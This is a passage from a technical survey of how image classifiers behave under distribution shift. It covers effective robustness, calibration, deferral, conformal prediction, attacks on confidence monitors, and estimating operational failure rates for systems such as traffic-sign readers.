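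Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. With about ten workers per image, a mediocre photograph sometimes gets a high frequency by luck. The Flickr pool probably contained many mediocre photographs, whereas ImageNet's photographs had already been screened. A new image therefore tended to be harder to recognise than an old one with the same measured frequency. When 40 fresh workers judged each image, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy unexplained, give or take 1.5.

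The new test was therefore harder than its designers intended, and the original drop in accuracy probably overstates how fragile the models are. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets, so the new photographs may be harder mainly for models.

### Accuracy on the line

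Whatever caused the drop, it was predictable. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

This linear fit cannot hold for very weak models, because it predicts a negative accuracy on the new data when accuracy on the original test is below about 18%. A line fits better after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used in randomised smoothing. The last column below comes from a probit line drawn through only two models, AlexNet and PNASNet.

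| Model | Original test | New test | Straight line | Probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Give each model a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and let the model classify the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

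accuracy = Φ( (s − m) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5, with σ = 1, lowers the accuracy of a model with skill 1 from 76% to 64%, and that of a model with skill 2 from 92% to 86%. The models' ranking never changes, and plotting new accuracy against original accuracy on the probit scale gives an exact line. Recht and colleagues do not offer this as the true explanation, but it shows that the line requires models to broadly agree on which images are hard.

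In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely the pattern holds. On two rebuilt versions of the CIFAR-10 test, a straight line fitted to probit-transformed accuracies on the original and new tests explained over 99% of the variation in new accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more images of the same kind moved models along the same line.

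### Effective robustness

If better models do better on new data anyway, a higher score on new data does not show that a training method has made a model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. With Recht and colleagues' straight line, two invented models compare as follows.

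| | Original test | New test | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 62% | 57.5% | +4.5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 67% | 68.6% | −1.6 points |

Model A is more robust in this sense, but B is still the better choice for the new data. A method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Suppose a method produced A from a network that scored 75% on the original test and 63% on the new data, almost exactly on the line. The method would have raised effective robustness by about 4.5 points but lowered accuracy on the new data by 1 point. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new data relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

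They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, including many trained to resist corruption or attacks. Most of the training methods gave little or no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy under corruption, and −0.05 with resistance to PGD attacks.

Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points of accuracy on the rebuilt test, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicted. Another model scored slightly below the line's prediction despite training on 300 million images.

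Adversarial training improved effective robustness in a test that scored models on their worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly, as an image and its perturbed copy do. On one video dataset, the effective robustness of adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that dataset than ordinary ones.

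### The reply

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that artificial tests have little bearing on real shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, toys and embroideries. They also collected a set of shop-front images from Google StreetView. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 networks. AugMix and DeepAugment are the augmentation methods that did well on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark.

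| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Combining the two methods lowered the error rate on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. The team also gathered 1,000 naturally blurred photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. On the French shop fronts, however, the error rate roughly doubled regardless of which augmentation was used. Using photographs from an older camera or from earlier years had little effect on the error rate.

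These results contradict Taori and colleagues less than they seem to. Augmentation that distorts textures helps when the real change is in texture or sharpness, but it cannot teach a network what a French pharmacy looks like. Taori and colleagues also found a benefit on the renditions, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in calling their findings a resounding validation of artificial benchmarks, because their evidence on real corruption covers only blur, not fog or snow.

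### Why CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of from class labels. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP models lost 6 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. They were also much more accurate on sketches, renditions and objects in unusual positions than standard models with the same ImageNet score.

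In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of images, their variety, the captions, the descriptions used for classification, and the loss function. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

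To isolate the effect of the captions, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained some networks on the captions and others on the class labels, using the same pictures. The caption-trained networks stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models. In another experiment, the team trained a network on 15 million web images without their captions, then fine-tuned it with class names found in the captions by simple text matching. This network performed about as well as one given CLIP-style training on the same images.

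Fang and colleagues conclude that almost all of the gain comes from the variety of the training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments do not show whether variety makes a network better at handling unfamiliar images or simply makes fewer test images unfamiliar.

The gain can also shrink during fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously as developers adapted a pretrained model to a particular task.

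### Hospitals, cameras and regions

Unlike ImageNet's variants, which are research datasets, the *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that arise in real uses. It includes medical images, satellite images and text, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). Miller and colleagues used three of its tasks to test whether accuracy on the old data predicts accuracy on the new data.

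| Task | What changes | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 0.98 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | cameras in new places | 0.54, or 0.88 for pretrained models |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | a new hospital | no clear line |

R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for. On the tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Since guessing would get half of the answers right, a developer who knew only the original score could not tell an excellent detector from a useless one. Averaging each design's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make the new accuracy easier to predict.

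Researchers have designed many training methods for such shifts, called domain generalisation methods. The developer supplies data from several sources, such as five hospitals, and typically adds a penalty to the loss that discourages the network from relying on patterns found in only one source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

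Part of the difficulty is that a developer with no labelled data from the new hospital cannot directly check how strong the penalty should be. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties also interfere with ordinary learning, which lowers accuracy on old and new data alike. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as this does not raise the ordinary training loss. The 2020 comparison predates both that method and WILDS, so it shows that the early evidence for these methods was weak but does not rule out that some can work.

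### When the relation breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images and on versions with added fog, with an R² of 0.99. For Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but this noise changes each pixel independently. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which a line appears if the shift scales the data's variation equally in every direction. The model also assumes that the shift does not depend on the network being tested, so it does not cover attacks.

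Models with higher accuracy on old data sometimes have lower accuracy on new data. For example, a tumour detector might rely on the shape of the cells, which would give the right answer 85% of the time at any hospital, or on the darkness of the stain, which would give the right answer 90% of the time at the original hospitals but 50% at a new one.

| How the model decides | Original hospitals | New hospital |
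|---|---|---|
| By shape | 85% | 85% |
| By shape on half of the slides, by stain on the rest | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| By stain | 90% | 50% |

The model with the best original score is the worst one for the new hospital. *Rethinking GA2Ms* calls this a correlation shift, because a misleading clue stops working. It contrasts this with a diversity shift, where the inputs are unfamiliar but the right way to classify them is the same.

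Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tended to have lower accuracy on data from a different distribution. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy will miss this pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noise in the training data can also produce this inverse relation when the inputs contain many irrelevant features.

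### Models that may have seen the test

The linear trend has held in some newer tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger versions of DeiT3, a transformer, lost less accuracy under shift, but attributes this improvement to their better ordinary accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes a similar tendency in language models, and therefore subtracts the effect of ordinary performance before testing whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another.

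When a model is trained on web data, it is often unclear whether the test data are new to it. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut a ResNeXt-101's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, while pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its error rate by only about 1 percentage point. Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, which ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude. Hendrycks and colleagues say that without access to the training images, they cannot tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram-trained model. Li and colleagues later raised the same objection to ImageNet-C.

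A good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a setting that the web covers poorly. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-type models with corruptions that a language model had proposed for six fields of use, and found that robustness varied substantially. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that strong vision-language models may do much worse on medical images, charts or unusual viewpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a model with a good benchmark score may fail when users have different goals or interact with it differently.

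### Which shifts can a laboratory score stand in for?

An ordinary test score is a good basis for ranking models when the new data come from a similar source by a similar process, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. The satellite results suggest that this can extend to images from later years. The score does not give the new accuracy itself. For that, a developer needs the line, and fitting one takes labelled new data and several models. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) explores a way to do without the labels.)

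A corruption score can indicate how accurate a model will be under real changes of the same kind, and the evidence for this is strongest for blur. It is a poor substitute for testing the model on data from another country.

Neither score reliably predicts accuracy at a new hospital with different staining, or anywhere else a model may rely on clues that hold only where its data came from. In these cases, the developer should label a random sample from the new site and measure the model's accuracy on it. With 400 images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, easily small enough to distinguish a detector that is right 95% of the time from one that is guessing.

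## Can a model's confidence be trusted when its inputs change?

A classifier gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, called its confidence. If confidence fell whenever accuracy did, an operator could detect the drop in accuracy without labelling new images and pass low-confidence cases to a person.

### Probabilities and rankings

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, a tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

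calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

With 100 predictions in two bins:

| | Lower bin | Upper bin |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 40 | 60 |
| Average confidence | 60% | 95% |
| Correct | 26 (65%) | 48 (80%) |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15, or 11 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the result doesn't show that this model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one.

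Good calibration does not ensure that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each classify 75 of 100 images correctly. The first has 75% confidence on every image, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 25 answers are wrong. The second has 99% confidence on each image it gets right and 98% on each one it gets wrong. Its calibration error is about 24 points when all the images are put in a single bin, yet checking its 25 least confident answers would reveal every mistake.

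The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second scores 1.

The standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. If two labels score 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98%, and dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 88%. Developers choose the number that best fits a held-back set of labelled images. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes which of two predictions has the higher confidence, so it cannot improve the ranking.

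### Calibration under corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption at five severities. One method, an ensemble, averages the probabilities from ten networks trained separately, each starting from different random weights. Another, dropout, averages many runs of one network with random parts switched off in each run.

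Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method the team tested as the corruption became more severe. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild corruption, so a test on clean images would not have revealed which ones would stay well calibrated under severe corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its calibration error rose sharply with severity. It can correct only the network's overconfidence on the images used to set the temperature. If a network is 95% confident and 90% accurate on clean images, scaling can lower its confidence to 90%. If heavy blur then lowers accuracy to 50% but confidence only to 80%, the network is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

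Ensembles did best on both image datasets. Suppose five networks are each 95% confident that a clear photograph shows a car, so their average is also 95%. In fog, three of them stay at 95% but the other two drop to 10%, and the average falls to 61%. Any one of the first three, used alone, would still be 95% confident. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the benefit came simply from having more weights, but doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

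The ranking of the methods varied across datasets. A method that learns a probability distribution for each weight did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the team could not get it to work well on larger tasks. On data about clicks on online advertisements, dropout overtook ensembles once more than 60% of the values in certain columns had been replaced at random. Temperature scaling gave worse probabilities there than no recalibration.

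Most methods also gave high confidence to their answers on images from outside the task, for which no answer could be right. The evidence best supports ensembles among the methods tested, but even their confidence becomes less accurate as the inputs change.

### Passing doubtful cases on

A model's uncertainty can still rank its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, even after a change in the inputs has made the predictions much less accurate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested a network that marks which pixels of a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels. It measured each pixel's uncertainty by how much the predictions varied between repeated runs. The overlap score in the table is 1 when the marked vessels match the true ones exactly. The last column shows how much the error rate fell on the remaining pixels after the system deferred the most uncertain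 quarter of each image's pixels to a person.

| Noise and blur | Overlap | Ranking | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti points out that strong degradation lowered overlap by 75% but the ranking score by only 14%. That comparison understates the ranking's loss, because a useless ranking scores 0.5, not 0. Measured from 0.5, the ranking score fell by about 42%, and deferral became much less useful. On photographs from two other collections, with different cameras and patients, the ranking score hardly changed (0.850 on the original collection, 0.846 and 0.835 on the others), while overlap fell by about 0.065.

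The evidence is thin. The main test set has 20 images, and the paper gives ranking scores of both 0.722 and 0.838 for what appears to be the same method on the same images. That difference is as large as the drop in score under strong degradation.

Deferral works worst when a model is confidently wrong. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* compares three networks on scans from two outside datasets. When they missed the tumour completely, two of the networks had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to flag the error. The third, a transformer, had an average of about 0.98. The other two were overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on the other, so correcting their confidence using either dataset would have made it less accurate on the other.

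A system may also defer to a larger model instead of a person. In Mitra and colleagues' pair of networks, the small network classifies an image itself if its confidence is at least 70% and otherwise passes it to the large one. They scored the quality of these decisions from 0 for random deferral to 1 for ideal deferral. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered this score from 0.686 to about 0.35. Under the mildest noise, the large network alone classified 84% of images correctly, while the pair classified at most about 58% correctly. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor deferral lowered accuracy by about 19 points. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to below 10%, so better deferral could not have helped.

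When the images got gradually worse over 30 frames, the small network deferred fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, the share it deferred fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The answers also changed less often from frame to frame. An operator who watched only for unstable answers or more deferrals would have thought the system was doing well.

Vision-language models can be confidently wrong too. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions about images with 19 types of corruption. When an answer stayed right, the model's confidence in it fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. Corruption turned 23% of the right answers into wrong ones. For these, the published averages imply that the mean of the confidence before and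 after corruption was about 84%, so if confidence in the right answers averaged 90%, confidence in the wrong ones would average about 78%. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers tend to change under corruption, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in use. They also warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities.

### Checking whether an answer is stable

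Another way to look for errors is to alter the image slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the answer stays the same with how little the model's confidence changes.

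On clean images, consistency was worse than confidence at ranking errors. For one group of networks, consistency scored 0.819 and confidence scored 0.876, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. This is because an alteration can change the network's answer only if it closes the gap between the scores. If "cat" scores 6 and "dog" scores 4, it must close a gap of 2 to change the answer to "dog". An unstable answer therefore usually has a small gap, which the original scores already show. Among images with similar gaps, the alterations moved the scores by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong.

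Noise is different because it inflates the gap. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points. Consistency ranked errors better than the gap did, by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise. An answer that changes after blurring may therefore have depended on the noise.

Kalita and Singh then trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence. The table shows how much adding consistency improved the ranking on noisy images.

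| Labelled images used to train the combination | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that developers have already seen and labelled. Noise was an exception, because the consistency score did better than the gap there without training on labelled examples of the shift. But over all 19 corruptions it did slightly worse than confidence, so an operator would need to know that the images were noisy before choosing it.

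Stability also doesn't reveal every kind of error. In one of Kalita and Singh's datasets of retinal scans, an abnormality called drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as any others. This change in frequency is an example of label shift, and correcting for it raised the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53% across all the networks tested.

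*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) measures how much a model's probabilities could change, for a fixed input, before its prediction changed. One of the paper's measures also depends on how common the input is. Suppose a model is 90% confident about a patient whose combination of symptoms has a probability of 1 in 100, and 99% confident about a patient whose combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Confidence ranks the second prediction as more reliable, but this measure ranks the first higher because the model has much less evidence about the rare combination. The paper reports that such measures can rank predictions by reliability better than confidence does, with or without distribution shift, and that combining the two can do better still. The tests used simple classifiers on small tables of data, so the result may not apply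 to image networks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can also use a model's confidence to roughly estimate its accuracy on new, unlabelled images. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of clean images above it equals the model's accuracy on clean images. If the model is right on 90% of clean images, and 90% of all clean images have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 72% of the new images exceed that threshold, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 72%.

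In Kalita and Singh's tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this estimate was off by 4.9 points on average. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.1 points, and using consistency in place of confidence gave 12.4. An estimate that is off by about 5 points can still reveal a collapse in accuracy.

But the method works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. After concept shift, such as a new definition of a disease, the model gives the same scans the same confidence as before, although more of its answers are wrong.

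### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage. It works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. For 80% coverage with nine labelled images:

1. For each image, record 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the results, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
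2. Multiply the number of images plus one by the coverage, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 is 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.60.
3. For a new image, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.60, or 0.40.

If the model gives "cat" 48%, "dog" 42% and "fox" 10%, the set contains "cat" and "dog". If it gives "cat" 95%, the set contains only "cat".

The guarantee requires the ten images, nine old and one new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It has an 80% chance of ranking among the first eight, in which case the set includes the correct label. If the new image comes from thick fog and the old ones don't, its value is more likely to rank ninth or tenth, and the guarantee no longer holds. The sets may not get larger as a warning. If noise makes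 the model 95% confident in a wrong label, the set contains only that label.

Kalita and Singh use the same argument, without labels, to certify that none of their six alterations will change an answer. Their method certifies an answer if the gap between its two highest scores exceeds a threshold set on clean images. With false certificates limited to 5% of all images, the method certified 23.2% of clean images, and almost none of those answers changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it certified at most 0.8%, which is too few to be of much use, although none of those answers changed.

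Weighting can restore coverage if the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled images show clear weather and 100 show fog, and the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. The set contains the right label for 95% of the clear images and 50% of the foggy ones, or 90.5% overall. At a new site where half the images are foggy, coverage at the same threshold falls to 72.5%.

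The developer can weight each clear image by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each foggy one by 0.5/0.1, or 5. He then lowers the minimum probability until the weighted coverage is 90%. This might happen at a minimum of 0.10, with 98% coverage in clear weather and 82% in fog. The exact method also gives the new image a weight, which makes the threshold slightly stricter. Kalita and Singh cite Tibshirani and colleagues' 2019 paper on this kind of shift.

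Weighting works only for covariate shift, in which the relation between images and labels stays the same. The old images must also include every condition that occurs at the new site, because weighting cannot make up for a missing one, such as snow. Large weights also make the threshold less certain. In the example, the 1,000 weighted images estimate it about as precisely as 360 unweighted ones would. Coverage is still an average over all images, so it remains lower for foggy images than for clear ones.

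If an attacker can move an image by at most an ℓ2 distance r, randomised smoothing limits how far the attack can lower the smoothed probability of the right label. With r = 0.25 and smoothing noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.40 can fall to 0.23 at worst. If a system originally includes every label with a smoothed probability of at least 0.40, lowering that threshold to 0.23 therefore preserves its original coverage under attack, provided that the unaltered images are exchangeable with those used to set the original threshold.

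Lowering the minimum probability makes the sets larger. At most two labels can have a probability of 0.40 or more, but four can have 0.23 or more. With r = 0.5, the minimum drops to 0.105, and a set can contain nine labels. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a set of nine would give the user almost no information.

### Attacks on confidence

An attack that changes a model's answer usually makes the model very confident in the new one. In Kalita and Singh's tests on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a clean image had higher confidence than one attacked with PGD only 37% of the time at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and 2% of the time at 8/255. A monitor that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore reject clean images before attacked ones. An operator could treat very high confidence as suspicious instead, but an attacker who knew this could end the attack as soon as the answer changed, before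 confidence rose that high.

Consistency did better against these attacks, with a detection score of 0.83 at 2/255. Kalita and Singh then designed an attack that is also meant to keep the answer stable under the six alterations. The table gives their results at 4/255 for four of the networks, with the emphasis on stability increasing from row to row.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | Detection score |
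|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

They conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model while staying stable. The middle row is less reassuring, because 70% of those attacks succeeded and detection was not far above chance. They did not try stronger attacks, and many earlier detectors failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

An attacker may also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. In the two-input model from the PGD example, a budget of 0.12 can move the score by up to 0.36. Suppose a system accepts answers with at least 70% confidence and sends the rest to a person.

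| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, score lowered from 1.10 to 0.74 | 75% | 68% | sent to a person needlessly |
| Wrong answer, score raised from 0.60 to 0.96 | 65% | 72% | accepted |

Robust accuracy counts the first input as a success, since no allowed perturbation makes the answer wrong. An attacker could still use such inputs to overwhelm the reviewers, or to force a two-network system to run the network that needs more computation every time. The model's answer to the second input was already wrong before the attack, so the attack does not lower robust accuracy either, but it prevents the check that would have caught the mistake.

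A developer who relies on a confidence monitor should therefore test it with attacks that target the confidence. Smoothing can also provide a guarantee for confidence. With σ = 0.5 and an attacker limited to r = 0.2, accepting only smoothed probabilities of at least 82% guarantees that the unaltered image would have reached 70%. The stricter threshold stops attackers from getting doubtful answers accepted, but makes it easier for them to force unnecessary reviews. A monitor that uses a separate signal, such as a visibility sensor, avoids both problems as long as the attacker cannot alter that signal too.

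## How do robustness tests become an estimate of failure in operation?

To estimate how often a model will fail in operation, a developer has to know which conditions it will meet, how often each occurs, and how often the model fails in each. No single benchmark score gives this failure rate.

### Three sources of uncertainty

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) gives three reasons why a model's answer may be wrong, based on a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed earlier.

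- **Model fit**: the model makes mistakes even on good inputs, because what it learned only approximates the real relation between inputs and answers.
- **Input quality**: rain, darkness or a dirty lens causes further mistakes.
- **Scope compliance**: someone uses the model outside its intended scope, the conditions under which it is meant to work. An example is a model tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads.

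Kläs measures model fit with ordinary test error. He suggests using synthetic images of bad conditions to assess input quality, because real ones are hard to collect. He does not discuss corruption benchmarks or distribution-shift tests. Corruption tests correspond well to input quality. Shift tests correspond more loosely to scope compliance, since a test at a new hospital measures how much accuracy a model would lose there but not how often people will use it there.

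Some conditions can count as either poor input or a departure from scope, depending on what the developer has promised. If a traffic-sign reader is meant to work in snow, its errors in snow count towards its failure rate. Otherwise, the system has to recognise snow and stop answering.

A scope is also limited in time. One of Kläs's examples is the set of valid German traffic signs as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017, so a test set from 2016 was slightly out of date a year later.

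### Adding up the conditions

Within the intended scope, the total failure rate is a weighted sum:

failure rate = Σ (frequency of the condition in use) × (error rate in that condition)

The list of frequencies is the operational profile. With invented figures for a traffic-sign reader:

| Condition | Share of signs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.5% | 0.40% |
| Rain | 12% | 2% | 0.24% |
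| Glare | 5% | 6% | 0.30% |
| Snow | 3% | 15% | 0.45% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.39% |

The system misreads about one sign in 72. A developer who tested only on clear images would have expected one in 200, and one who took the plain average of the four error rates would have expected one in 17 (5.9%). Snow affects only 3% of the signs but causes a third of the errors.

The total also depends on where people drive. If snow becomes twice as common and clear weather becomes rarer by the same amount, the failure rate rises to 1.83% even though the model has not changed. Each percentage point that moves from clear weather to snow adds about 0.145 percentage points to the failure rate.

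The frequencies have to be shares of signs, not of driving time, because a snowy country road may have fewer signs per hour than a dry city street. Some errors also matter more than others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that reading a red light as green is dangerous, while reading a green light as red only affects performance. A developer can use the same formula to calculate a separate total for dangerous errors.

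A standard corruption benchmark doesn't supply realistic frequencies for conditions such as rain or fog, because its severity levels don't correspond to measured amounts of either. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) combined historical records from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap to produce 2.7 million plausible driving situations. They then drew situations at random and added the matching defects to photographs of traffic signs, using nine types of defect that included rain, haze, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. Heavy rain therefore appears in their test set about as often as would be expected from the weather records. The defects are still artificial, so the error rates are only as realistic as the image processing.

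The sum also leaves out conditions that nobody listed. A cautious developer can add a row for these and assume the model always fails in them. If unlisted conditions made up 0.5% of signs, the total in the example would rise from 1.39% to 1.88%. More than a quarter of the estimated failures would then come from conditions the developer never tested.

### How many test images are enough?

Each error rate in the sum is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the tester used 400 images for each of the four conditions, the total of 1.39% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Almost all of this margin comes from the clear-weather error rate, because 80% of the signs are seen in clear weather. Dividing the same 1,600 images differently, with about 940 in clear weather and 180 in snow, would reduce the margin to just under 0.5 points.

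When a system fails very rarely, the test may produce no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the same limit as for random noise:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n, with 95% confidence

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 signs, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The same rule limits how common unlisted conditions can be. If a developer examines 600 randomly chosen signs and all of them fit the listed conditions, the developer can say with 95% confidence that other conditions make up less than 0.5% of signs.

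The trials have to be independent, so frames from the same video can't each count as one. Groß and colleagues worked with 39,209 photographs, which came from only 1,307 approaches to a sign, with about 30 frames each. If the model had read every frame correctly, counting each approach as one trial would support a claim of at most about one failure in 436 approaches. Counting each photograph as a trial would wrongly suggest a limit of one failure in 13,000 photographs.

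Their results show that errors in successive frames are strongly correlated. The model misread 7.89% of single frames. If those errors had been independent, it would have misread more than half of ten frames for about one sign in 26,000. In the experiment, a majority vote after ten frames was wrong for 3.69% of signs, because rain or a dirty lens tends to spoil every frame in the same way.

### Uncertainty wrappers

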